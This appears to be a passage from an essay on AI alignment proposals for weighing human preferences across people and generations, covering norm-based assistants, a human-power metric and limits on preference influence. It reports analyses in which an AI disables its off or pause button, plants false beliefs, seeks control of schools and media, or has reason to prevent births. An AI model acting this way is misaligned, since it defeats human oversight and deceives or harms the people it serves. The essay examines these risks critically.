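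It is hard to say what the AI should do when it can't rank its options. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or ask a human, but he admits that none of these is ideal. If the choice is between K and R, doing nothing lets fashion and birth rates determine what later people value. Asking a human lets whoever is asked decide. If the AI waited and asked the people of 2100, they would have a say, which they wouldn't have in a sum fixed in 2026, but by then the AI would have spent decades influencing what they want.

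Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful AI whose objective is open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that one whose objective is uncertain won't unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim, and the second is doubtful. An AI that couldn't decide between K and R might still seek control of schools and the media, since that would help it bring about either.

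### Norms that fit the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and an AI that serves only the preferences can miss those values and reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. This would lead to many systems with different norms instead of one AI serving humanity's combined preferences. They also doubt that anyone will build the single AI, because planning for everybody's preferences at once would be computationally intractable and any developer able to build it would lack an incentive to make it impartial.

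On their account, raters in RLHF already apply norms. Someone who marks a response as less harmful is judging it by a standard, not reporting what she wants from life, so the case for equal weighting is weaker. Developers might choose raters from the groups that a kind of harm affects most, partly because they know more about it. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, the copyright holders could still have a veto.

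For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, and when she faces two options that seem incomparable, it helps her understand them without claiming to know which is better. It lets her values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It may refuse to help her harm others. Such an assistant would help Nadia practise the violin, and would accept it if she later came, on her own, to prefer recordings.

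An assistant that earns a score for each task may still have a motive to influence its user. Suppose it usually earns 10 for a recipe and 4 for a business plan. If it adds up its scores over time, it has a reason to persuade her to ask for recipes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it complete preferences among histories in which it gets the same requests at the same times, and no preferences between histories in which the requests differ. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it gets. This seems a better use of incomplete preferences than leaving hard moral questions open, because it removes a specific motive for manipulation. They say it remains unclear how to build such a system at scale.

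The people of 2100 can't take part in today's negotiations, so they have no say in the norms set now, just as they would have none in the weights of an aggregate objective. But they may be able to renegotiate those norms later. If many systems have limited roles, people can change the norms for one of them without having to overrule an AI that controls everything. This is an advantage over a fixed weighted sum of preferences, but only as long as the systems stay limited.

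People may also be unable to agree on the norms that matter most for later values. The majority that wants everybody's descendants to share its religion won't easily agree with people who fear indoctrination about what a school assistant may teach a five-year-old. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist approaches, which look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, but somebody still has to decide which objections are reasonable. They also concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in a person's values, which the good assistant needs to do every day.

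### Adding up options instead of preferences

An AI could avoid the question of what people want by giving them the means to get whatever they might want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective of this kind. It starts from a list of goals a person might have, each of which is an event, such as Nadia playing in an orchestra. For each goal g, the AI estimates V(g), the probability that she would achieve it if she had that goal, given her knowledge, habits and mistakes and what other people are likely to do. Her power, measured in bits, is

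W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ is a number above 1, such as 2. If Nadia can choose between two outcomes with certainty, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and she has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and she has 0 bits. The AI therefore values reliable options more than a larger number of unreliable ones.

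The AI adds up −2^(−W) across people, apart from an adjustment that discourages uneven power over time. Two people with 1 bit each have a total of −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If the AI took away one person's last choice, she would have 0 bits and her term alone would be −1, so no amount of extra power for the other person could make up the loss.

The AI forms no beliefs about which goals people have, and it assumes those goals could change at any time. It would gain nothing by persuading Nadia to prefer recordings, because her power depends on whether she *could* become a violinist, not on whether she wants to. It would also gain nothing by making people content, as in E. Of all the proposals, this one most simply removes the AI's motive to make people easier to satisfy.

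Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. They also calculated that the AI might ask for confirmation twice before obeying a command if the person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time. The grid is far too simple to show how the objective would work in a society.

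However, their analysis finds that the AI would usually disable a button that could destroy it, and might disable its pause button if it thought itself very helpful. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will act, if those beliefs led them to cooperate better. So it could still have reasons to change people's minds, but not to give them easier goals.

The list of goals does much of what normalisation did in the sum. Nadia's freedom to join any of eight orchestras is worth 3 bits if the designers list each orchestra as a separate goal, and nothing if they list only "plays in an orchestra". The designers must also decide whether Ann's possible goals include settling what her grandchildren believe. If they list that goal, giving Ann power over her grandchildren's minds counts as a gain for her, and the AI has to weigh it against the power the grandchildren lose.

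Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human could cause problems. Their formula could create one such problem because every person contributes a negative number. If the AI counted whoever was alive at the time, it would have a reason to prevent births. Two people with 1 bit each give a total of −1, while one person with 1 bit gives −0.5.

The objective can also violate the Pareto condition. If everyone would prefer one excellent option to eight poor ones, an AI that had to choose between them would provide the eight. The objective is still an aggregate, but of people's options rather than their preferences, and using it requires someone to judge that options matter more than what people would choose to do with them.

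### Limits on how minds may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think an AI can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern that influence directly. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Like Carroll and colleagues, they model a person's preferences as something the AI's actions can change. They track her beliefs separately, and also include the way the AI presents information and options, which designers can change. The AI tries to increase her well-being, as well as it can estimate it, within five limits:

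- It must not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- At the end, she must not regret too much of what happened.
- It must not move her preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- It must not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

The third limit has two parts. At each moment, the distance between her expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline must stay below a maximum, and the distances added up over time must stay within a budget. Suppose we measure Nadia's enthusiasm for the violin on a 100-point scale, with a maximum distance of 3 points and a budget of 10. An AI that makes her 2 points keener in the first year and never influences her again always stays below the maximum. But the difference uses 2 points of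 the budget every year it lasts, so the AI exceeds the budget in the sixth year.

A good violin teacher would fail the same test, and so would almost any lasting influence measured over a century. Designers could allow a larger budget for longer periods or change the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor, which would let the AI influence Nadia about as much as a tutor would. The choice of baseline therefore largely determines what counts as too much influence.

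The limit on regret doesn't protect people from engineered contentment, because the people in E would regret nothing, so the other limits would have to rule it out. Kanwal and Tran present their five limits as one possible set and leave the distances, budgets and baseline open. They accept that a baseline of no intervention can preserve addiction or discrimination, and that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. They also leave populations of interacting people to later work. A designer would still have to weigh one person's well-being against another's, so for now their proposal limits an aggregate objective without replacing it.

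### Where can people see the trade-offs?

A defender of the weighted sum can reply that it at least makes its trade-offs open to argument. Its designers have to state who counts, as of what date, on what scale and with what weight. Someone who objects to the result can point to the number she thinks is wrong. A norm such as "respect people's autonomy" doesn't show how far Ann's wishes must give way to Ben's until the AI faces a case in which they conflict. Kanwal and Tran make a similar case for their own framework, which they think would expose moral commitments that designers otherwise leave implicit.

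This is a good argument for publishing a formula, but it applies less well to the resulting AI. A company could announce that its chatbot gives everyone equal weight when its reward model follows a Borda count of pooled votes. Even if the system did sum people's utilities, "equal weights" would leave out how those utilities were normalised, which can decide the result. And no citizen could inspect eight billion utility functions over world-histories.

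The as-if argument does suggest a more modest use for the sum, which is to check an AI that has some other objective. Suppose an AI that follows norms takes a step that will lead to K instead of R. If Ben and Cy each have a weight of 1, the sum favours that step only if Ann's weight is above 1.4, and the public can ask whether anyone would defend giving her that much weight. If no set of positive weights would favour the step, some other option, or a gamble between options, would have been better for at least one of them and worse for nobody. The check requires only rough estimates of what people want, and the AI doesn't have to maximise anything.
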